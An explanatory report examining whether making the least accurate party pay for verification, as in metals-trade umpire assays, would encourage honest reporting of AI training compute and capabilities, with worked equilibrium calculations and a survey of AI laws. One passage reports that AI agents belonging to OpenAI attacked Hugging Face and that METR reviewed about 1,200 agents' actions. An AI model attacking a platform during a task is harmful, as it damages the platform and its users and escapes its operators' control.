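# Making the least accurate party pay for verification: effects on honest reporting of AI compute and capability

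## The rule and the problem it addresses

Under the furthest-pays rule, when people disagree about a number, the one whose report is furthest from an independent expert's finding pays the expert's whole bill. Suppose a buyer reports that a shipment contains 100 units, the seller reports 110, and the expert finds 103. The buyer was off by 3 and the seller by 7, so the seller pays. If the expert had found 107, the buyer would have paid.

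Metals traders write this rule into their contracts and call the expert the umpire. Law Insider's *Cost of Umpire Assay* reproduces one such clause from Stillwater Mining's refining agreements. Under the clause, the party "whose result is further from the umpire's" pays for the umpire's assay. If the umpire's result is the exact mean of the two parties' results, they split the cost equally.

The rule is appealing because a party that exaggerates will more often be the one further off, and so will more often pay. Governments now have a similar problem with artificial intelligence. Developers state how much computing power ("compute") they used to train a system and what the system can do. Outsiders have reasons to doubt these statements, and checking them costs money. Whether the same rule would make the statements more honest depends on several things the shipment example leaves out.

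### Terms

It helps to put money on the example. Say each unit is worth $1,000 to the seller and the expert charges $2,000.

A *reporter* is a party that states a figure someone else may check. The buyer and the seller are both reporters. The *verifier* is an independent third party that measures the same quantity, reports the result as the *verifier's figure*, and charges the *verification cost*, written C in formulas. The *settled figure* is the final number used for payment in a trade or for regulation of AI. A reporter's *stake* is what it gains or loses through the settled figure, excluding the verification cost. The seller's stake is $1,000 per unit of change in the settled figure.

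Calling the verifier over every small difference would be wasteful, so many schemes have a *tolerance band*, which is the largest difference between figures that the parties accept without a check or a charge. With a band of 12 units, the reports of 100 and 110 would not have gone to the expert.

*Measurement error* is honest random error in a figure, and its typical size is the standard deviation, σ. A *misreport* is a report that differs from what the reporter believes to be true, so a reporter can be badly wrong without misreporting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a data-centre operator might declare a run of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps used to measure compute) when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The operator may have left out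 the repeated calculations that the verifier counted, without lying. This is not really measurement error either, since repeated calculations can only increase the count.

The verifier makes errors too, so the rule can charge the more accurate party. It compares each report with the verifier's figure because nobody knows the true value. Suppose the shipment holds 106 units and the expert's figure of 103 is an ordinary miss for an expert whose σ is 3. The seller, at 110, was closer to the truth than the buyer (4 units off against 6) but still pays the bill. Verifiers of AI compute may well have a large σ. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a core problem is that there is no simple way to work out how fast an AI chip is computing, even with analog sensors mounted outside the chip.

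### The rule in symbols

Write r₁ and r₂ for the two reports and v for the verifier's figure. Reporter 1 pays

- C if |r₁ − v| > |r₂ − v|
- 0 if |r₁ − v| < |r₂ − v|
- C/2 if the two distances are equal.

When the reports differ, the distances are equal only if v is halfway between them, so this is the same rule as in the Stillwater clause. In the example, the halfway point is 105, so the seller pays if the verifier's figure is below 105 and the buyer pays if it is above.

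Who pays depends only on whose figure is furthest from the expert's. If the expert had found 90, the buyer's 100 would have been off by 10, but the buyer would still have paid nothing because the seller's 110 was off by 20. The furthest-pays rule can therefore assign the cost when both parties are wrong, which is awkward under ordinary loser-pays rules. David Bartos' *Arbitration Expenses* (2019) explains that the unsuccessful party in arbitration usually bears the cost, but it also describes a New Zealand dispute over milk payments in which both sides were unsuccessful. A drawback of the furthest-pays rule is that the charge does not grow with the size of the error. With the buyer at 100 and the expert at 103, the seller pays $2,000 for reporting 110 and would pay the same $2,000 for reporting 150.

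### Three decisions in any scheme

The designer of such a scheme must decide when to verify, which figure counts afterwards and who pays the verifier. The furthest-pays rule determines only who pays, but people can easily credit it with effects of the other two decisions.

Take the choice of settled figure, which is the job of the *settlement rule*. Suppose the seller's own measurement was 103, so that its report of 110 was a misreport, and the expert also finds 103. If the parties settle on the verifier's figure, the seller has gained nothing by exaggerating and owes $2,000. Now suppose they settle on the average of all three figures instead. An honest report of 103 would have given an average of 102. The report of 110 gives 104⅓. That is worth about $2,333 to the seller, who pays the $2,000 bill and comes out $333 ahead. The payment rule is the same in both cases, and in one of them lying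 pays. (Final-offer arbitration is another possible settlement rule. The arbitrator there must choose one party's figure and may not choose a value in between.)

The decision on when to verify matters for a similar reason. If the parties call the expert for one shipment in ten, chosen at random, the seller's expected bill for a misreport drops from $2,000 to $200. For the other nine shipments, the parties have to settle on a figure using the reports alone.

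### Other ways to pay the verifier

The table shows what the buyer and the seller would owe under the furthest-pays rule and five alternatives, using the same reports (100 and 110), verifier's figure (103) and bill ($2,000).

| Payment rule | Buyer owes | Seller owes | How a reporter's own figure affects its charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furthest-pays | $0 | $2,000 | All or nothing, by rank |
| Equal split | $1,000 | $1,000 | No effect |
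| Reporter always pays (here, an audit of the seller alone) | $0 | $2,000 | No effect |
| Public payment | $0 | $0 | No effect |
| In proportion to error | $600 | $1,400 | The charge rises with the error, up to C |
| Fine on top of the bill | $0 | $2,000 plus the fine | The charge can exceed C |

Equal splits, audits at the reporter's expense and public payment may be good ways to pay for verification, but they don't by themselves reward an accurate report, because the seller owes the same amount whatever it reports. Any incentive to report honestly has to come from elsewhere, such as basing the settlement on the verifier's figure.

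Splitting a fixed bill in proportion to error looks gentler than the furthest-pays rule, but each additional unit of error costs a party less than the one before, which is roughly the opposite of what a designer would want. If the buyer is 3 units off, the seller's first unit of error costs it $500, while going from 7 units to 8 costs it only about $55 more.

The theory of costly claims shows how large a charge on error has to be. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) models people who claim shares of an estate too small to satisfy them all. Each claimant pays one rate per unit on the true part of a claim and an equal or higher rate on the false part. Truthful claims are everyone's best choice exactly when the rate on true claims is no higher than the smallest gain from one more unit of claim, and the rate on false claims is at least as high as the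 largest such gain. If the first condition fails, honest people will claim too little, and if the second fails, people will inflate their claims. The result applies to the shipment example only by analogy, because nobody there is dividing an estate. By that analogy, a $55 charge for another unit of exaggeration does not deter a seller if that unit adds $333 to the seller's payment, as it does when the parties settle on the average of three figures.

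A fine can exceed C, because a legislature can set it at any level. But someone then has to decide when a wrong figure deserves punishment, and if the verifier is noisy, that person will sometimes punish honest reporters.

### Who reports what

In the shipment example, two parties report the same quantity and want opposite things from the settled figure. This arrangement is rare in AI, though a developer and the cloud company that rents it chips could come close. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers report each customer's total compute twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, or to accredited auditors. A regulator could compare such a report with the developer's own. The two would cover the same quantity only if the developer used a single provider or its providers pooled their records. Because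 customers can spread work over several clouds, the proposal recommends an information-sharing platform. Unlike a metal buyer, who loses when the seller exaggerates, a cloud provider may also lose nothing when a good customer reports too little.

Several developers might instead each report their own figure. The verifier would check them all, and the least accurate developer would pay. Because their quantities differ in size, the scheme needs a common scale for error. For example, developer A might report 100 when the verifier finds 110, while developer B reports 1,000 when the verifier finds 1,050. B would pay if error were measured in units (50 against 10), but A would pay if it were measured as a percentage (about 9% against 5%).

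If only one developer reports, there is no rival report to compare with its own, so the rule needs a tolerance band instead. The developer pays for verification if its report differs from the verifier's figure by more than the band, and otherwise the regulator pays. With a band of 5 units and a verifier's figure of 103, the developer would pay if it reported 110 but not if it reported 107. This is strictly a different rule from furthest-pays, though a related one, because it compares the report's error with a fixed limit instead of another party's error. It fits most existing AI regulation, where each developer answers separately to a government.

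### Why developers and states report compute and capability

Some laws use training compute to decide which developers they cover. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A developer slightly above the threshold has a reason to underreport its compute, and one whose system shows a dangerous skill has a reason to understate that skill if a strong result would require costly safeguards. The same company may want its systems to look as capable as possible to customers and investors. States have mixed motives too. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists detecting and deterring breaches of an agreement and building confidence among the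 purposes of verification. A state under an agreed limit would presumably want its compute to look small, while one hoping to impress a rival would want it to look large.

### Whether anyone uses the rule for AI

As of October 2026, no AI law, international agreement or evaluation programme is known to use the furthest-pays rule.

Much AI reporting has no mandatory verification to pay for. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act do not require independent audits (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). New York and Illinois charge large developers towards the cost of running the regime, but these general charges do not depend on the accuracy of any developer's figures.

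Illinois goes further and will require yearly audits from 2028. The developer hires the auditor and may pay it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* describes the audit as checking whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, without evaluating what the model can do. Such an audit does not generally produce a number, so it cannot be used to measure how far off a report is.

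The rule might conflict with the law. The Illinois General Assembly forbids developers from making "any payment or the amount of any payment" depend on the audit's results, presumably to stop companies from rewarding auditors for favorable findings. The furthest-pays rule is consistent with that aim because the verifier receives the same fee whatever it finds. But the developer's payment does depend on the result, so the ban, read literally, could cover it. The text of California's SB 813 reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) has almost the same wording. SB 813 sets up a system for designating "independent verification organizations" but does not require developers to hire one.

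In the European Union, the regulator is the European Commission's AI Office, which may evaluate a general-purpose model itself or through independent experts. Providers that refuse access face fines, according to the Commission's *Article 92* page. The chapter on evaluations in the Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) covers access to models and the choice and independence of experts, but it has no clause that bills a provider for an inaccurate figure.

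After AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the evaluation organisation METR examined what about 1,200 agents had done. According to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the work used roughly $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's own models, which OpenAI provided for free. OpenAI therefore bore this cost, and would have done so however accurate its own account had been. The sum is small for such a company, at less than 0.1% of the $500 million in yearly revenue above which Illinois counts a developer as large.

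The rule is also missing from at least one prominent list of proposals. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) worry that an auditor who depends on the audited company for money will go easy on it. They consider other sources of funding, including insurers, funds run by regulators, business customers and an industry levy, but recommend none of them yet because there is little evidence on how well they work. All of their options change where the money comes from, and none ties a company's share to the accuracy of its reports.

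The negative finding is firmest for the statutes, whose texts are public, and less firm for draft treaties and private evaluations. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually give evaluators access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. One of those contracts could contain a furthest-pays clause without outsiders knowing.

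## How metals traders use the rule

In the metals trade, the furthest-pays rule comes at the end of a procedure called an assay exchange (an assay is a laboratory measurement of metal content). The earlier steps determine whether the parties go to the umpire.

Traders need the procedure because refining is slow. A refiner could find out how much gold a shipment holds by recovering all of it, but Esbensen and Vogel (2023) explain in *Unsubstantiated complacency re. the “assay exchange” paradigm* that both parties want to close the deal long before that. So they settle the deal using measurements of small samples. The customer gains if the settled figure is high, and the refiner gains if it is low.

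### From the melt to the umpire

Suppose a mine sends a lot of doré, which is impure gold cast into bars, to a refiner. Valcambi's *Assaying* describes what happens next at one Swiss refinery. Valcambi weighs the lot and melts it so that the metals mix evenly. Its laboratory drills samples and tests them to check that the mix really is even, and if it isn't, Valcambi melts the lot again. The laboratory then prepares three equal samples, usually of 5 grams each, and the client's representative seals them. One is for the client and one is for Valcambi's own measurement. The third stays sealed in case the parties need an umpire. (The procedure in Sabin Metal's *Settlement* has a fourth sample, held in reserve.)

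Each side measures its own sample. For gold, laboratories usually use fire assay, in which they separate the precious metal with molten lead and weigh it. The two sides exchange results on an agreed date. If the results differ by no more than the trade's tolerance, called the splitting limit, the parties settle on the average and nobody pays an umpire. Umicore's *Guidelines for Resolving Refining Settlement Discrepancies* (2024) set this limit at 0.3 weight percent for customers who exchange assays.

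If the difference is wider, the third sample can go to an umpire laboratory from a list both parties have accepted. Many contracts rotate the work among several laboratories, lot by lot or shipment by shipment.

A wide difference doesn't always lead to an umpire, though. Under a lead concentrate contract from the Cerro Los Gatos mine, reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of ASSAYING Clause in Contracts*, the parties must first try to agree on a figure. Datamine's *Assay Rules*, part of the manual for a program that mining companies use to manage contracts, notes that a buyer and seller may take the average anyway, which saves both time and money. At Valcambi, either side may ask for both assays to be redone. If the new results are still too far apart, the party whose new result is furthest from the umpire's pays the umpire's bill. A party that exaggerated the first time can therefore back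 down before the umpire sees anything, already knowing what the other side reported.

The umpire tests a sample from the same lot, taken in the same way as the other two, so if the sampling was poor, all three laboratories can agree closely on a wrong number. This is the main complaint in Esbensen and Vogel's article, and it matters for honesty as well as accuracy, because the refiner often does the sampling. Umicore, for instance, takes all the samples, including the umpire's. A refiner whose samples contained too little gold could report its measurements truthfully, win every umpire case and still underpay its customers. *The Elephant in the Room*, a later version of the article, reports that some sellers guard against this by asking for details of the sampling procedure or sending a supervisor to watch.

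### Why both sides report at the same moment

In this example, the lot weighs 2,500 troy ounces and is about 80% gold, and the splitting limit is 0.10 percentage points. Gold is worth $4,500 an ounce, roughly the year-end price that analysts forecast in a survey by LBMA, the trade association for London's bullion market. Each 0.01 percentage point of gold content is then a quarter of an ounce, worth $1,125.

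Suppose the mine measures 80.04% and the refiner measures 80.02%. If both report truthfully, they settle on 80.03%. But if the refiner sees the mine's result first, it can report 79.94%, exactly 0.10 percentage points below the mine's figure. The parties then average the two without an umpire and settle on 79.99%. The refiner saves an ounce of gold, worth $4,500, with no risk of paying for an umpire.

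With a simultaneous exchange, the refiner has to guess the mine's figure. If the refiner reports 79.94% and the mine reports 80.05%, the difference is over the limit and the lot can go to the umpire, where the refiner's figure will probably be further from the umpire's result. Either side can still shade its figure a little, but it can't fit its misreport exactly to the other's number.

Umicore and its customer fix a time and then exchange their results by email, in person or by telephone. In the process that Datamine describes, neither side gives its result until both have announced that theirs are ready, so a party that never announces that it is ready could hold up the settlement indefinitely. Two Gold Resource contracts on Law Insider address this with a deadline of 45 days from the sealing of the samples. After that, the party that is ready notifies the other, and if it hears nothing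 for 15 days, its own assay becomes final, except in cases of fraud or obvious error.

The parties do not always exchange results simultaneously. Umicore also offers an arrangement in which it sends its result first for the customer to review. Its standard customers receive a proposed settlement, which they have 15 days to dispute.

### Two settlement rules and one cost clause

Suppose the refiner reports 80.00% and the mine reports 80.16%. The difference is over the limit and neither side will change its figure, so they send the third sample to the umpire. The final figure depends on the contract.

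Under Umicore's guidelines, the umpire's figure is final if it lies between the two parties' reports. If it lies outside them, the parties use the middle of the three figures. The middle figure is therefore final in both cases. Valcambi words the second case differently, making final the result of the party closest to the umpire's figure, but that result is also the middle one.

Under the Cerro Los Gatos and Gold Resource contracts, if the umpire's figure lies between the two reports, the parties instead take the average of that figure and the nearer report. If the umpire's figure lies outside that range, they also use the middle of the three figures.

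The cost clause in all these contracts is the furthest-pays rule.

| Umpire finds | Settled figure, middle of three | Settled figure, average with the nearer party | Who pays the umpire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.06% | 80.06% (2,001.5 oz) | 80.03% (2,000.75 oz) | Mine |
| 80.08% | 80.08% (2,002 oz) | 80.08% (2,002 oz) | Half each |
| 80.10% | 80.10% (2,002.5 oz) | 80.13% (2,003.25 oz) | Refiner |
| 80.20% | 80.16% (2,004 oz) | 80.16% (2,004 oz) | Refiner |

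(At 80.08%, exactly halfway between the reports, the Gold Resource contracts make the umpire's figure final.)

Being the party further from the umpire's figure costs much more under the averaging rule. If the umpire finds 80.10% instead of 80.06%, the mine receives one more ounce under the middle-figure rule, worth $4,500, but two and a half more under the averaging rule, worth $11,250. Most of that comes from a jump at the halfway point, 80.08%. If the umpire's figure is just below that point, the refiner is nearer and the settled figure is about 80.04%. If it is just above, the mine is nearer and the settled figure is about 80.12%, which gives the mine two more ounces, worth $9,000.

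The party who pays the umpire's bill changes at the same point, but the bill is much smaller. Esbensen and Vogel put a typical analysis at $1,000 to $2,000 per element. So if parties report honestly under an averaging contract, the cost clause may be only a small part of the reason, because the settlement rule already penalizes the party whose result is further from the umpire's, and by several times as much.

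Averaging has a drawback too, because it lets the nearer party's report move the settled figure. If the umpire finds 80.10%, a mine that reported 80.14% gets 80.12%, and one that reported 80.16% gets 80.13%. Under the middle-figure rule, both would get 80.10%.

Datamine's software offers ten settlement rules. Under one of them, the assay closest to the umpire's prevails outright, which is effectively final-offer arbitration. The manual also describes a variation used for coal, called a challenge, that works without an umpire. The parties average their results if the difference is within the limit and otherwise use the seller's.

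The parties can apply the cost clause separately to each lot and each metal. A mine whose gold figure is less accurate than the other party's, but whose silver figure is more accurate, would then pay only for the gold analysis.

### Setting the splitting limit

The sensible width for a splitting limit depends on how precisely the laboratories can measure the material. If the limit is too narrow, random error sends honest laboratories to the umpire, and if it is too wide, real disagreements never reach the umpire.

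Dave Murray, in *Deleterious Metals & Their Impact on Splitting Limits & Assay Exchanges*, a 2021 conference talk about work at the refiner Asahi, uses a formula from a 2015 LBMA paper by J. Forrest, M. Hinds and M. Theron. It rearranges Student's t-test, a standard test of whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain:

limit = t × S × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

S is the standard deviation of repeated measurements of the same material, which the formula assumes is the same at both laboratories. The first laboratory reports the average of n₁ measurements and the second the average of n₂. Averages vary less when they include more measurements, which the square root accounts for. If both laboratories report honestly, the typical difference between their averages is S × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). A difference more than t times this size is unlikely to be due to chance, where t comes from a published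 table.

For example, suppose each laboratory averages four measurements and S is 0.05 percentage points. The typical honest difference is 0.05 × √(1/4 + 1/4), or about 0.035. At the usual 95% confidence level, the t value from the table is about 2.45, so the limit is about 0.087. Two honest, equally precise laboratories would differ by more than this about one time in 20. If the material were harder to measure, so that S doubled, the limit would double too.

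In practice, Murray says, the parties usually negotiate the limit, and it is "almost becoming a commercial term". They may copy an old contract or react to higher metal prices, and they often give little thought to what the laboratories can achieve. The limits vary. One Gold Resource contract sets the limit at 0.5 grams of gold per dry tonne, while the one that covers copper sets it at 1.5 grams.

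The limits can be far wider for platinum ores than for gold bars. In an article for LBMA, Peter Gaylard, a metallurgist who spent about 30 years in the platinum industry, gives the example of a small producer that ships 90 tonnes of concentrate a day, worth about $550,000, to a smelter. The splitting limits run from 6% for platinum and palladium to 12% for gold and iridium. Across all the metals, the two laboratories' results could differ by about $35,000 on one day's shipment without going to an umpire. Gaylard says these limits were typical of how well laboratories performed in 2012, so narrower ones would have sent many honest results to the umpire. He also finds that errors in weighing and sampling, which the limits don't cover, raise the total uncertainty to about $45,000.

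### Asahi's two mines

Murray's talk has some of the few public numbers on how often assays go to an umpire and who wins. He compares doré from two mines with the same owner. The doré from both mines was about 80% gold, but one mine's contained 3% arsenic and 0.65% lead, while the other's had only traces of arsenic and 0.08% lead. Arsenic and lead make gold harder to sample and measure. Across 75 melts from the two mines, the standard deviation of four repeated gold assays was on average seven times higher for the high-arsenic doré.

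Both feeds had the same splitting limit of 0.10%, or about 2.5 ounces of gold. Murray used the t-test formula to calculate what the limits should have been and how many lots would have gone to the umpire under them.

| | High arsenic and lead | Low arsenic and lead |
|---|---|---|
| Lots sent to the umpire under the 0.10% limit | 27% | 5% |
| Limit from the formula | 0.32% | 0.064% |
| Predicted share sent to the umpire under that limit | 8% | 12% |
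| Umpire cases that Asahi won | 80% | 86% |

For the difficult feed, the contract limit was less than a third of what the measurements could support. A limit that matched the measurements would have cut the umpire rate from 27% to 8%, removing about 70% of the cases, where the formula attributes the differences to chance. For the clean feed, the limit was too loose, and in about 7% of lots the parties averaged their results even though the difference looked too large to be chance.

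The formula doesn't fit perfectly. Murray doesn't state a confidence level, but if he used 95%, equally precise and unbiased laboratories would exceed the calculated limits about 5% of the time, and he predicts 8% and 12%. The results were therefore further apart than the scatter in repeated measurements would suggest. The figures don't show whether one laboratory was less precise than the other, the samples differed, somebody's equipment was slightly off, or somebody deliberately shaded the results. Murray calls the formula a guideline and says its assumptions of equal precision and no bias are unrealistic.

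He takes Asahi's winning record as further evidence that the laboratories were unequal. He calls both mine laboratories excellent, but says that a refiner typically has more resources, a more specialised laboratory and longer experience with the method. Asahi also ran repeats or extra samples on 80% of the difficult lots to get the best number it could. If its contracts had the usual cost clause, the mines paid for most of the umpire cases, yet nothing in the talk suggests that they misreported. The less precise laboratory will tend to lose under the furthest-pays rule even if everyone is honest.

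The umpire may also be less careful than the refiner. Murray warns that Asahi can't expect the umpire to do the same extra work on a difficult lot, and so can't rely on it to keep the settlement accurate.

This is thin evidence from one refiner's conference talk about two mines, and LBMA notes that the presentations in its proceedings are not peer reviewed. The standard deviations are based on the 75 melts, but Murray doesn't say how many umpire cases there were. A win rate of 86% could be as few as six wins out of seven.

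### Does the umpire's bill keep people honest?

Some people in the trade think the rule discourages dishonest reporting. In their *Spectroscopy* article, Esbensen and Vogel write that the parties can submit any result they like, but that anyone who tries to skew the outcome faces "an in-built near certainty for a heavy punishment". The punishment is the umpire's fee, which they call "always (very) expensive". They base this claim on the rule itself and offer no data.

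Esbensen and Vogel then took back most of this claim in the version published in LBMA's magazine, *Alchemist 110* (2023). They repeat that punishment is nearly certain, but drop the word "heavy". In a footnote to that sentence, they say that paying the umpire is "barely an incentive not to manipulate the result", because the fee of $1,000 to $2,000 per element is much less than a party can gain by adjusting its result even slightly. Vogel probably knows what umpires charge, because he works for Alfred H. Knight, one of the three laboratories on Umicore's list of approved umpires.

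The footnote is more convincing than the sentence it is attached to. On the 2,500-ounce lot, a $2,000 fee is worth less than half an ounce of gold, or less than 0.02 percentage points, which is under a fifth of the splitting limit. In 2023, when Esbensen and Vogel valued gold at about $62,000 a kilogram (roughly $1,930 an ounce), the same fee was worth about one ounce. Unless umpires raise their fees along with the gold price, the deterrent weakens as gold becomes more valuable.

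Punishment is also far from certain. A party that exaggerates pays only if the lot goes to an umpire and that party's figure is further from the umpire's than the other party's is. At Asahi, 95% of the clean lots never went to an umpire, and a misreport that stays within the splitting limit can't send a lot to one.

The claim does hold for large exaggerations. If the mine measured 80.00% and reported 80.50%, the difference between the two parties' figures would almost certainly exceed the limit, and the mine's figure would almost certainly be further from the umpire's. Under the middle-figure rule, the mine would then gain next to nothing and owe the fee. The settlement rule is the main deterrent, since the $2,000 fee is small for a lot worth $9 million.

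Traders may also be honest for reasons unrelated to the fee. Esbensen and Vogel note that Swiss law requires a party to provide the exact assay result, though most countries have no such requirement. Valcambi's assayers are certified, and a government office supervises them. A mine and a refiner that deal with each other for years presumably also have a relationship to protect. Even if Swiss assays were perfectly honest, it would be hard to say how much the umpire's fee had contributed.

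No published study seems to have measured deliberate bias in exchanged assays. Merks (1995), in *Precision and Bias For Settlements*, argued that mines and smelters should measure and monitor bias in the assays they exchange, since the exchange accounts for a large part of the risk in a settlement. But bias here means any consistent error, whether it comes from a badly calibrated instrument or a dishonest manager.

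The records needed for a better test probably exist, but the companies that hold them have little reason to publish them. Software like Datamine's stores the seller's, buyer's and umpire's results for each lot, and can count how many umpire cases each side won, lost or shared. A researcher with enough of these records could check whether sellers tend to report higher results than the umpire and buyers lower ones, and whether the gap widens when the metal price rises and the umpire's fee stays the same. A gap that widened with the price would suggest that people were misreporting results for money, because errors from a faulty instrument wouldn't depend on the price.

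## What a party reports when verification is certain

Nobody has published the records that would show whether making the less accurate party pay the umpire keeps metals traders honest, but we can calculate what a self-interested party would report. The calculation is easiest if the verifier measures every time, there is no tolerance band, and the two parties send sealed reports at the same time.

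### When only the bill matters

Suppose at first that neither party cares about the settled figure and each only wants to avoid the $2,000 bill. Both expect the expert to find about 105 units, with a standard deviation of 3.

Each party should then report 105. If the buyer reports 105 and the seller reports 109, the seller pays whenever the expert finds less than 107, the halfway point. This happens about 75% of the time, so the seller's expected bill is about $1,500. If both had reported 105, they would have split the bill and paid $1,000 each.

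The median of the verifier's possible figures is the value that the verifier's actual figure is equally likely to fall above or below. A party that reports the median never expects to pay more than half the bill. If the other party reports a higher figure, the halfway point between the two reports lies above the median, so the other party pays more than half the time. The same holds if the other party reports a lower figure. Political scientists use this reasoning to explain why two candidates who only want to win both move towards the median voter.

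The median can differ from the average. Suppose one time in ten a contaminated sample leads the expert to find about 80 instead of about 105. The average finding drops to 102.5, but the median drops only to about 104.6. The parties should report the median, because being 25 units off in the rare case costs no more than being slightly off.

The median can also differ from the truth. Suppose the shipment holds 107 units and both parties know that the expert's instrument reads 2 units low. Reporting 105 is then a misreport, but it gives a party the lowest expected payment. A seller who insists on 107 while the buyer reports 105 pays 63% of the time. The rule gives parties a reason to predict the verifier's result, which encourages honesty only if that result is correct.

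Reporting the figure the verifier is expected to find may be harmless, or even useful, when the disagreement is about definitions. A data-centre operator who knows that the verifier counts repeated calculations has a reason to count them too, which makes the two figures comparable.

### Honest errors cost money too

Now suppose that the verifier is exact and each party honestly reports its own measurement. The errors are independent, unbiased and normally distributed (they follow the bell curve), with standard deviations σA and σB. Party A pays with probability

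(2/π) × arctan(σA/σB).

We can see why by dividing each party's error by its own standard deviation and plotting the two results as a point, with B's on the horizontal axis and A's on the vertical. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. A's error is larger when that direction is steep enough, and the steep enough directions span an angle of arctan(σA/σB) out of the π/2 in each quadrant.

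If the parties are equally precise, each pays half the time. If A's errors are typically twice as large as B's, A pays about 70% of the time. If they are ten times as large, A pays about 94% of the time. With a $2,000 bill, a party whose errors are twice the other's could save about $410 per check on average by becoming equally precise. This is a reason to buy better instruments, but a weak one unless there are many checks.

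This formula assumes that every lot goes to the umpire. On that assumption, Asahi's win rates of 80% and 86% would mean that the mines' errors were about 3.1 and 4.5 times as large as Asahi's. But at Asahi only lots with wide differences could go to the umpire, and a wide difference usually means that one laboratory made a large error, more often the less precise one. Under the same assumptions about errors, but allowing for the 27% and 5% of lots that went to the umpire, ratios of only about 1.7 and 1.6 would produce those win rates. A modest difference in precision can therefore leave one side with most of the bills.

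An imprecise verifier makes the outcome more random. If the verifier's own error has standard deviation σV, A pays with probability

1/2 + (1/π) × arcsin[(σA² − σB²) / √((σA² + σB²)(σA² + σB² + 4σV²))].

If A's errors are three times as large as B's, A pays about 80% of the time when the verifier is exact. When the verifier is as imprecise as A, A pays only 62% of the time, and B pays the other 38% despite being more precise.

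### What a party does with information the other lacks

A party that knows more than the other may have a reason to hide most of what it knows. Suppose the buyer hasn't measured the shipment and will report the usual 105. The seller has measured it and expects the expert to find about 111, with a standard deviation of 3. If the seller reports 111, the seller pays when the expert finds less than 108, which happens 16% of the time. If the seller reports 106, the seller pays only when the expert finds less than 105.5, which happens about 3% of the time. The seller's best report is barely above 105. That report shows that the seller thinks the usual figure is too low, but gives almost no clue that the seller thinks it is 6 units too low.

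Entrants in forecasting contests have the same problem if only the closest forecast wins. Those who can guess what the others will forecast should take that into account in their own forecasts, which may end up quite different from their best estimates.

The seller in the example hides its information because it can predict the buyer's report. Suppose the buyer also measures the shipment, with an error the seller can't predict and that is equally likely to be too high or too low. The seller then can't gain by choosing a side. It pays when its own error is larger than the buyer's, so it should report the figure it expects to be closest to the expert's, which is 111. Most real cases probably fall in between, because a party with a rough measurement would sensibly lean towards the usual figure, which makes its report partly predictable.

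With three or more reporters, a prize for the most accurate creates different incentives from a bill for the least accurate. Suppose three forecasters all expect 105 and report it. If the closest wins a prize, each has a one-third share of it. A forecaster who moves to 105.1 wins almost half the time, so the forecasters have a reason to spread out their reports. If the furthest pays a bill instead, moving to 105.1 raises that forecaster's expected share from a third to slightly more than half, so the forecasters have a reason to keep their reports close together. Lessons from single-winner contests may therefore be misleading about the furthest-pays rule with three or more reporters.

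*Final-Offer Arbitration Under Incomplete Information* (Samuelson, 1991) studies a related setting in which both sides have private information and the arbitrator must choose one side's figure. The outcomes were only "crudely responsive" to the merits of the case, but the procedure should cost less to run than one designed to extract everything the parties know.

### When the parties want different settled figures

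The parties now have a stake in the settled figure again. Each extra unit is worth w to the seller and costs the buyer w. Both parties know that the verifier's figure is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In the example, w is $1,000, μ is 105 and σ is 3. Both parties are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about how much money they make on average. They settle on the middle of the three figures, as under Umicore's guidelines.

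Suppose the seller reports μ + t and the buyer reports μ − t, so each exaggerates by t. The seller considers raising its report by one small unit.

The increase helps the seller only if the verifier's figure is above the seller's report, because otherwise the report isn't the middle figure. The verifier's figure is above the report with probability 1 − Φ(t/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable is less than z standard deviations above its mean. The seller's expected gain per unit is therefore w × [1 − Φ(t/σ)].

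The increase also raises the halfway point between the two reports by half a unit, which makes the seller more likely to pay the bill. Since both parties exaggerate equally, the halfway point is at μ, where the normal curve's height is 1/(σ√(2π)). The seller's chance of paying rises by half that height per unit, so each extra unit adds C/(2σ√(2π)) to its expected cost.

The seller stops exaggerating when the gain equals the cost:

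1 − Φ(t/σ) = C / (2wσ√(2π)).

The buyer faces the same calculation in the other direction. At this value of t, the parties are in equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own report.

In the example, the right-hand side is about 0.133, which gives t = 1.11σ, or about 3.3 units. The seller reports 108.3 and the buyer 101.7. Near the truth, the $2,000 bill acts like a charge of about $133 per unit of exaggeration, but the first unit, which brings the largest gain, is worth about $500. In Zumer and colleagues' model, the charge must match the largest gain, which here would require a bill of about $7,500.

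Neither party profits from the exaggeration, because on average the settled figure is still 105 and each party pays half the bill, as if both had reported 105. But a party that stopped exaggerating alone would lose money. If the seller reported 105 while the buyer still reported 101.7, the seller would save about $420 on the bill but lose about $1,000 on the settlement.

A side with more at stake exaggerates more. Suppose each unit were worth $2,000 to the seller and still $1,000 to the buyer. The seller would exaggerate by about 4.5 units and the buyer by 3.4. The seller would then pay about 58% of the bills, but the average settled figure would rise by only about 0.1 units, because the verifier's figure would be the middle one in most cases.

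The gap between the actual bill and the one needed for honesty is wider for gold. In the 2,500-ounce lot, each 0.01 percentage point of gold content is worth $1,125. If every lot went to an umpire whose figure had a standard deviation of 0.05 points, the umpire's bill would have to be about $14,000 to make both sides report μ. With a $2,000 bill, each side would exaggerate by about 0.07 points.

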